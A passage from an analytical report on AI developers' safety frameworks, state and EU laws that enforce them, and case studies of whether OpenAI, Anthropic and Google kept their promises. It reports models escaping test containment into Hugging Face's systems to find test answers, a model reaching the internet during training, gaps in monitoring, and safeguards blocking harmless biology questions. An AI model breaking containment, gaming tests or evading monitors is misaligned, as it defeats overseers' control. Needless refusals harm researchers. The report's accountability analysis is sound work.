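Readers can also check the reason a company gives for a redaction. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and only the public safety reason is clearly about information hazards. The company aims to briefly justify each redaction it discloses. Withholding a sample size as "intellectual property" may be legitimate, but the company cannot then defend the redaction as a way to keep dangerous information from terrorists.

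#### Showing the details to outsiders

If a detail really is dangerous, the company can show it to a government or an independent auditor, who can then tell the public whether it changes the conclusion. Anthropic's rules for external reviews would work this way. Reviewers who have seen a nearly complete report comment on whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether the missing material matters to any disagreement they have with the company.

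METR (2026) tried something similar outside biology when it reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published one review of the text it first received and another that reflected expected changes, with an appendix explaining how the two differ. This lets readers see what the reviewer thought before the company responded, which a single final review might hide.

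The same approach could be applied to biology. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August report, according to thezvi. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urge Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for novel weapons, run more tests with people and arrange independent risk assessments. To their knowledge, the company had last introduced an automated test for the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, with an earlier model.

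If a government keeps its review findings secret, the public learns only that a review took place. The company or the government should at least publish who did the review, which model and documents they saw, and whether they agreed with the company's conclusion. Without these details, a confidential review may improve safety but gives the public little reason to trust the company more.

### Whether companies overstate the danger

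Some biologists have the opposite complaint. In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological danger on weak public evidence, which may lead to harsh regulation and slow the search for new treatments. The biologist says Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

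The author's best argument is that outsiders cannot inspect the tests. A company can name a virology test and publish a score, but biologists cannot tell from this information whether the questions are sensible or the grading is right. The author therefore examined BioMysteryBench, a separate biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available, and reported finding several apparent errors within about an hour. In one problem, the expected answer was a human organ, although the data seemed to come from a mouse.

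These errors are a reason to ask for an independent check of the tests for dangerous capabilities, but they do not show that the tests are wrong. The author admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI companies, sponsored the post, and the author cites its essays in support. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it does not affect whether the mouse genes are there.

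Blocking dangerous biology questions also hinders legitimate researchers, even if the danger is real. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 biology questions comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 2% of harmless questions. Out of 10 million questions, it would stop 99 dangerous ones and about 200,000 harmless ones. That might be a good trade if one of the 99 could contribute to a pandemic, but a terrible one if the model offers nothing beyond what is in a textbook. SecureBio's tracking suggests that real figures can be much higher than 2%. One of Anthropic's models still left about 43% of harmless biology prompts unanswered after it improved.

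Anthropic nonetheless released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, because it was not certain that the new model fell below its threshold for novel weapons. In September 2026, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO reported that Anthropic had strengthened the limits in its latest models on biological research that could also be used to make weapons.

Judging whether these restrictions are too cautious requires knowing how many harmless requests a company blocks, how many dangerous ones it stops, and how much the model would have helped if it had answered. Companies rarely publish these figures together. Biologists who think the restrictions are excessive need them as much as readers who fear they are too weak. Companies should publish the share of harmless requests they block separately for ordinary users and approved researchers, because trusted access is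 supposed to reduce the burden on legitimate science.

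## Which commitments the law enforces

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that let a regulator fine an AI developer over its safety practices. The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each developer set its own thresholds. A company that misses a strict commitment can therefore break the law even if its model is safer than that of a company that complies by keeping a weak one. EU law is the main exception, because it requires developers to reduce the risk whatever they commit to in their frameworks.

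The California column below is based on the statute, while the New York and Illinois columns are based mostly on law firms' summaries. In this table, "Unconfirmed" marks a point to check in the text of the law.

| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
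| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones |
| Severe risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Figures unconfirmed; same exclusions as California | Figures unconfirmed; same exclusions as California |
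| Duty to follow own framework | Yes, in so many words | Yes, for companies that signed the Code | Likely, but unconfirmed | Must implement it, and auditors will check |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company, but they must be measurable and the Commission can judge the risk for itself | The company | The company |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Sensitive details in public summaries | Unconfirmed | Audit reports; others unconfirmed |
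| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | European Commission | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General |

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The requirement to comply makes a company's own commitments legally binding.

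The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. A developer could arguably meet the outside-testing requirement by writing that it hardly ever uses outside testers. Developers also choose their own thresholds, so California does not decide how capable a model must be before safeguards apply. The limited requirements were deliberate. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

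SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A framework that satisfies SB 53 has to cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but would fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework.

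The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". In biology, this means a developer can point to textbooks, but not to a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answers add nothing. California's baseline is therefore closer to Google's, which excludes generative AI, than to Amazon's or Meta's.

#### What the public gets to see

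When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. A system card can serve this purpose. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a partner access to Gemini for vaccine research would seem to count as deployment. If so, Google must publish its summary by the time the partner gets a new frontier model, even if Google calls the release "low-risk" and restricted.

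Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so they may help the state, but outside readers cannot check them.

Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. Omitting a sample size without explanation would be hard to defend under this rule. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and readers cannot check whether a redaction qualifies.

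SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban covers statements outside frameworks too, including blog posts and biology statements. A company that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind has not made a false statement, so the ban does not require it to keep the promise.

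Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company may therefore have nothing to report under that heading if the thief has not yet used the weights, although a warning would be most useful at that stage.

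#### Who can act on a violation

Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Smaller companies with frontier models must also publish basic information and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

SB 53 does not provide for audits, so the Attorney General depends heavily on published documents and on reports from employees. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Akerman, a law firm, says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026.

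### Where EU law goes further

The AI Act bases its duties on the model's risk rather than the company's framework. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a provider from these duties. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transition period, so a reader needs the model's release date as well as the company's name.

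The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, but may leave sensitive details out of any summary it publishes. The company chooses its own risk tiers, but they must be measurable. It also commits to go ahead with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Both requirements are stricter than California's. A threshold based on the word "significantly"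 is hard to call measurable unless the company has defined the word for the AI Office.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Either company may have changed its position since, and the Commission keeps a public list of who has signed. Meta still has to comply with the Act, so it must show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced the risks.

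#### How the Commission can check

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine for inadequate safety precautions is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports.

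An investigation usually begins with a request for information. For general-purpose models these requests are legally binding, and a company risks a fine if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can itself test the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to August 29. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

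In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that formal investigations could start in December or January. The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

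*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Some think it does not. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court took the narrower view, the Act would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, so EU law cannot yet be relied on to cover such models.

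### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own test for which companies were large. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced it with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

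The main difference from California is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law and can make rules under it. Davis Polk, a law firm, says the office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General others. An office with its own staff could require more of companies over time without a new statute, but this one had not yet started work in 2026.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they follow their frameworks. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it unique among the three states. According to a compliance sheet from Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report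 must be published within 30 days. The sheet also gives a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

An auditor of this kind checks whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework commits the company to two days of expert testing, the auditor can check whether that testing took place, but has no mandate to say that two days is too short. Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose what they are selling and leaves buyers to judge its quality.

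Illinois's fines match New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance and gives private citizens no right to sue. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, all three states exclude the same things from catastrophic risk, including harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A developer might use this exclusion to play down the risk from agents that run biological tools, but it would have to show that the harm came almost entirely from the tools.

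### Frameworks written for regulators

SB 53 lets the Attorney General act when a developer fails to follow "its own frontier AI framework", so the enforceable commitments depend on which document that is. OpenAI has both its Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. Anthropic has also had two documents since December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

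Some of the companies' most important promises are in the voluntary documents, including OpenAI's promise in the Preparedness Framework to halt development at the Critical level and Anthropic's duties to delay in the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which seems to fit all four documents. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with both of its documents. The company would reply that it published only one of them to satisfy the law. Until a court decides, it is unclear whether a promise that appears only in the voluntary document is enforceable.

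A promise is much safer if the regulatory framework repeats it or incorporates it by reference, which a reader can check by comparing the two texts. Some promises also sound more generous than they are. For example, OpenAI commits to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, with a justification, but SB 53 already requires this. In July 2026, shortly before the EU's powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its practices fit the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The account is a useful guide to what OpenAI thinks the Code requires, but the AI Office does not have to agree.

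Laws of this kind also give companies a reason to promise less, because a lawyer will usually recommend vague wording if strict wording can lead to a fine and vague wording cannot. This drawback is probably smaller than the benefit. With fines this low, the publicity around a violation would hurt a large developer more than the penalty. Before these laws, a company could also drop a promise without explaining itself to anyone.

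### Agreements without penalties

On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no legal force. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to run them, and to have an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

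The companies later agreed with the administration on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (December 2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What the companies agreed | Date | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | Duty |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 | Duty |
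| Have minimum standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Duty |
| "Aim to" have a board committee review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Goal |

These dates make the accord easier to check than most promises in the companies' biology statements, and the auditors should be working a year before Illinois requires any. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no penalty for missing the dates.

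Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports an argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could use older law to punish companies that break public commitments of this kind. This is plausible where the promise misled customers. It would also require an agency of the same administration to act against companies that the White House has praised.

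The federal government's testing of new models is even harder to judge. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a framework for these tests by early August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but the reviewers' findings are not public.

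It is also unclear whether the tests cover biology. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing hacking capabilities. Outsiders cannot settle the question while the framework's text is secret, so a company that cites federal testing as evidence about biological risk should say which tests the government ran.

The government's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become a weaker source of independent evidence. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials say the White House has asked the centre to report to it informally, which critics fear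 could let politics influence its findings.

### What Congress could change

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the summer. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in response to "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

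None of the three state laws appears to include such a power. The power would be a second exception to the rule that companies set their own limits, because the Secretary could stop a model below every threshold in its developer's framework.

The bill could also weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In November Trahan proposed replacing this clause with a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

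The technology industry wants one national standard because different rules in every state are expensive to follow. That complaint is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for frontier safety, where three states have used nearly the same template and reserve the heaviest duties for large developers. A federal minimum would keep the Illinois audits, which are the only planned check in state law on whether companies follow their frameworks.

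The administration has tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and the FTC has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. A company should keep following SB 53 unless a court or Congress tells it otherwise.

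### One broken promise under three sets of rules

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue writes in its framework that it won't release any model that reaches its biological threshold until outside experts have tested it. A new model reaches the threshold. The company is in a hurry, so it releases the model without those tests and writes in the system card that experts tested it.

In California, the Attorney General could base a case on the company's failure to run the tests it had promised and its misleading the public about them, without proving that the model was dangerous or the threshold sensible. If a court counted these as two violations, the maximum penalty would be $2 million, which the company earns in less than an hour. The case would probably begin with a report from an employee, because nothing in the system card would make outsiders suspicious.

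If the framework had said that the company "will strive to" arrange outside tests, the Attorney General would have a weak case on the missing tests but a good one on the false statement. If the company had removed the promise the day before the release, it would have had 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Until it did, outsiders could be judging the release by a framework that no longer applied.

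In the EU, the Commission could demand the test records and, if they were inadequate, evaluate the model itself. The legal question would be whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risk. The missing tests would be strong evidence against it, although it could argue that its own staff had done equally good work. If it had signed the Code, it would also have departed from its chosen method of showing compliance. The maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million, which is 300 times the amount in California, and the Commission could also restrict the model. Enforcement would probably take much longer, since in December the Commission was still assessing replies to its information requests about the summer's incidents.

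Now suppose the company has revenue of only $300 million, does not offer the model in Europe, and made the promise in a blog post. It is too small to be covered by California's penalty clause or by the New York and Illinois requirements to have a framework. The FTC might investigate if customers had relied on the post. Otherwise the company can delete the promise, and anyone who wants to hold the company to it will need a saved copy.

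## Checking whether companies did what they said

Regulators have only begun to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises, so most of the checking falls to journalists, watchdog groups and other readers. It takes five steps:

1. Find the version of the document that was in force on the day in question.
2. Quote the duty, with the condition that triggers it and any deadline.
3. Collect evidence of what the company did, preferably from someone other than the company.
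4. Note the company's explanation, and whether it came before or after the event.
5. Decide whether the company kept the duty, broke it or changed it beforehand. If the wording or the evidence does not settle the matter, the verdict is "not verifiable".

The steps work best when a commitment includes a number. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a three-month interval for testing models. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. The delay broke the commitment but did no obvious harm. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

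Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse at the same time. Some of its tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This can make a model look weaker than it is, although Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely. Outsiders could have proved the three-day delay by checking dates, but Anthropic had recorded the weak testing only in an internal report.

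The table gives a verdict on each of the main cases from 2024 to 2026.

| Case | Text in force | Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests, 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | Test every three months | Broken, by three days |
| Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Voluntary pledges to governments | Publish reports on major new models | Not verifiable, because the duty had no deadline |
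| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1, then 2.2 | Protect model weights from sophisticated insiders | Changed beforehand |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Not verifiable, though the wording favours the critics |
| OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Halt development at Critical | Not verifiable |
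| OpenAI's Astra in development, August 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Halt development at Critical | Kept, if the duty began when OpenAI made its finding |
| OpenAI's Astra at release, September 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Not verifiable |
| Anthropic's roadmap, 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4 | Report whether it met its goals | Kept |

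### A late card and an early edit

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics said Google had broken its promise to governments to publish reports on important new models. Google said it waited because the first version was only experimental.

Google's explanation that the model was experimental is weak, since an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if the public can use it. But Google's promise to publish a report had no deadline, so whether the company broke it depends on whether the report had to come out with the model. California has since removed some of this doubt by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model.

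On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. It released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard eight days later.

Anthropic met the requirement in force on the day of release and published the change, so it did not break its policy. In its change log, the company called the amendment a "minor revision" but did not say whether it already met the older standard. If it did, the amendment made little practical difference, but otherwise it spared the company either a delay or a breach. Compliance with the older standard is therefore worth checking when a company amends its policy this close to a release.

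### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that one set of these safeguards appeared to be missing. It claimed that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework and California's AI safety law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

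The disputed safeguards protect against a misaligned model, for example one that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. In the High cybersecurity entry of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the risk column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

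OpenAI says the condition about autonomy also applies to the safeguards. It told Nolan that the wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified its intent in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

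The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

An appendix to the framework supports the critics. It lists claims that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomous capability. This claim would be of little use if models without that capability were already exempt. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to argue in its safeguards report that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Its indirect tests might even have been enough to support that argument.

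The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the duty, because the duty applies to large-scale internal use. OpenAI's launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), listed safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access and enforcement, but outsiders do not know how widely its staff were using the model or what monitoring was in place during that use.

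Before ruling on the legal claim, a court would also have to decide which document counted as OpenAI's framework in February. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's law, but it published that document in May 2026, three months after the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

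### Whether OpenAI had a Critical model in July

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several experts told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the models seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company had promised to halt development.

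A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded that the flaws they exploited might not cover every level of severity.

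His concession affects only the first route. The attack looks more like the second, since the models had a test to pass and found on their own that they could attack another company. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy was not new or that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, and the framework defines neither term.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. On August 7 it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High, but it did not name the unreleased model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the promise to halt applied in July.

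The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence in the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked alone for days, which would seem to count as long-range autonomy, so the safeguards against misalignment would have been required even under OpenAI's reading. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use involving tools. According to Constantin, the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

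The case for a breach is stronger here than for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's remaining defence is that a cybersecurity test is not "large-scale internal deployment", another term the framework does not define.

### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

The April 2025 framework, which was still in force when OpenAI assessed Astra, contains four duties that bear on a model at or near Critical:

- If OpenAI expects a model to reach Critical, it must add safeguards during development.
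- Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
- The safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release.
- For a major release, OpenAI must publish its test results, its reasons for releasing the model and information about the safeguards.

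The table shows what OpenAI did, mostly according to its own announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face attack, paused models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before resuming it |
| The following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
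| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls; began monitoring all uses of Astra with tools |
| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller ones continued |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
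| September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited at first to a small group of testers |
| September 20 | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one got onto the internet during training |

#### Whether OpenAI halted when it should have

Whether OpenAI had to halt development depends on when the duty began. If it began on September 1, when OpenAI announced its finding, the company did not have to halt because it had already set out its new requirements. But the announcement did not change how dangerous Astra was. If Astra had already reached the threshold by August 7, OpenAI should have stopped all further development until it had specified a Critical standard.

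OpenAI did not stop training completely. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller training runs that continued while the largest one was on hold. It also says that OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the previous weeks, but doesn't say when they were complete. Readers therefore cannot tell whether training continued while Astra was Critical and no standard existed.

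OpenAI's practice supports the earlier date. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex that way in February. On August 7 it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it applied some of the consequences, such as stricter security and monitoring, but not a full halt.

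The framework makes the duty depend on OpenAI's assessment, so it seems fairest to say that the company fulfilled it. OpenAI also did much of what the rule is meant to ensure. It held back its largest run for weeks, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed the possible danger the day after the company reached its conclusion. A company that wanted to avoid the rule could have delayed that conclusion without anyone outside knowing.

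#### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI published fairly detailed evidence that Astra is dangerous. The model built a working attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in a browser, the model also found two previously unknown flaws.

The evidence that the safeguards work is more limited. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests therefore got past Astra's own refusals, leaving the classifiers and account monitoring to catch them. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

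These are large improvements, but the framework does not specify how large they had to be. AI Lab Watch made this criticism in 2025, writing that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so are not much of a commitment. If "sufficiently minimize" had meant refusing a set share of the jailbreak requests, Astra would have passed at 90% and failed at 95%.

News coverage adds little independent evidence about whether companies did what they said. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the Critical designation and the restrictions, but it relied on OpenAI's announcement, so the article and the announcement count as one piece of evidence.

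The September 20 incident is more informative because it tested the new controls in practice. A little over three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run, a model in training got limited internet access by using a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which computers use to find one another's addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

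The incident shows that OpenAI had been too confident in its containment, but it does not prove a breach of the framework, because limited internet access is far from the severe harm that the framework covers. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though a person or a monitor must notice the problem first.

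#### What the pauses show

OpenAI paused after the September incident, although no rule in the Preparedness Framework required it to. It may have gone beyond its written duties again when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

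Like Anthropic's six-week delay, these voluntary pauses are a poor guide to what the company will do next time. Outsiders also cannot confirm the details, because the August and September posts give the length of the first pause but not its start and end dates, and nobody outside OpenAI can see a training run stop.

### Anthropic's roadmap goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to check than most safety documents because it has target dates and a log of every change. Anthropic must report on the goals but is not required to meet them. By November 24, 2026, it had closed six goals or stages of goals.

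| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | Met by April, with two projects |
| Report on how data retention could improve safeguards | Met on March 29 |
| Complete the first phase of the security projects | Moved from May 15 to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Write a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July |
| Make internal red-teaming better than the company's bug bounties | Met in October, ahead of a January 2027 target |
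| Uphold Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave | Partly met, then retired in October |

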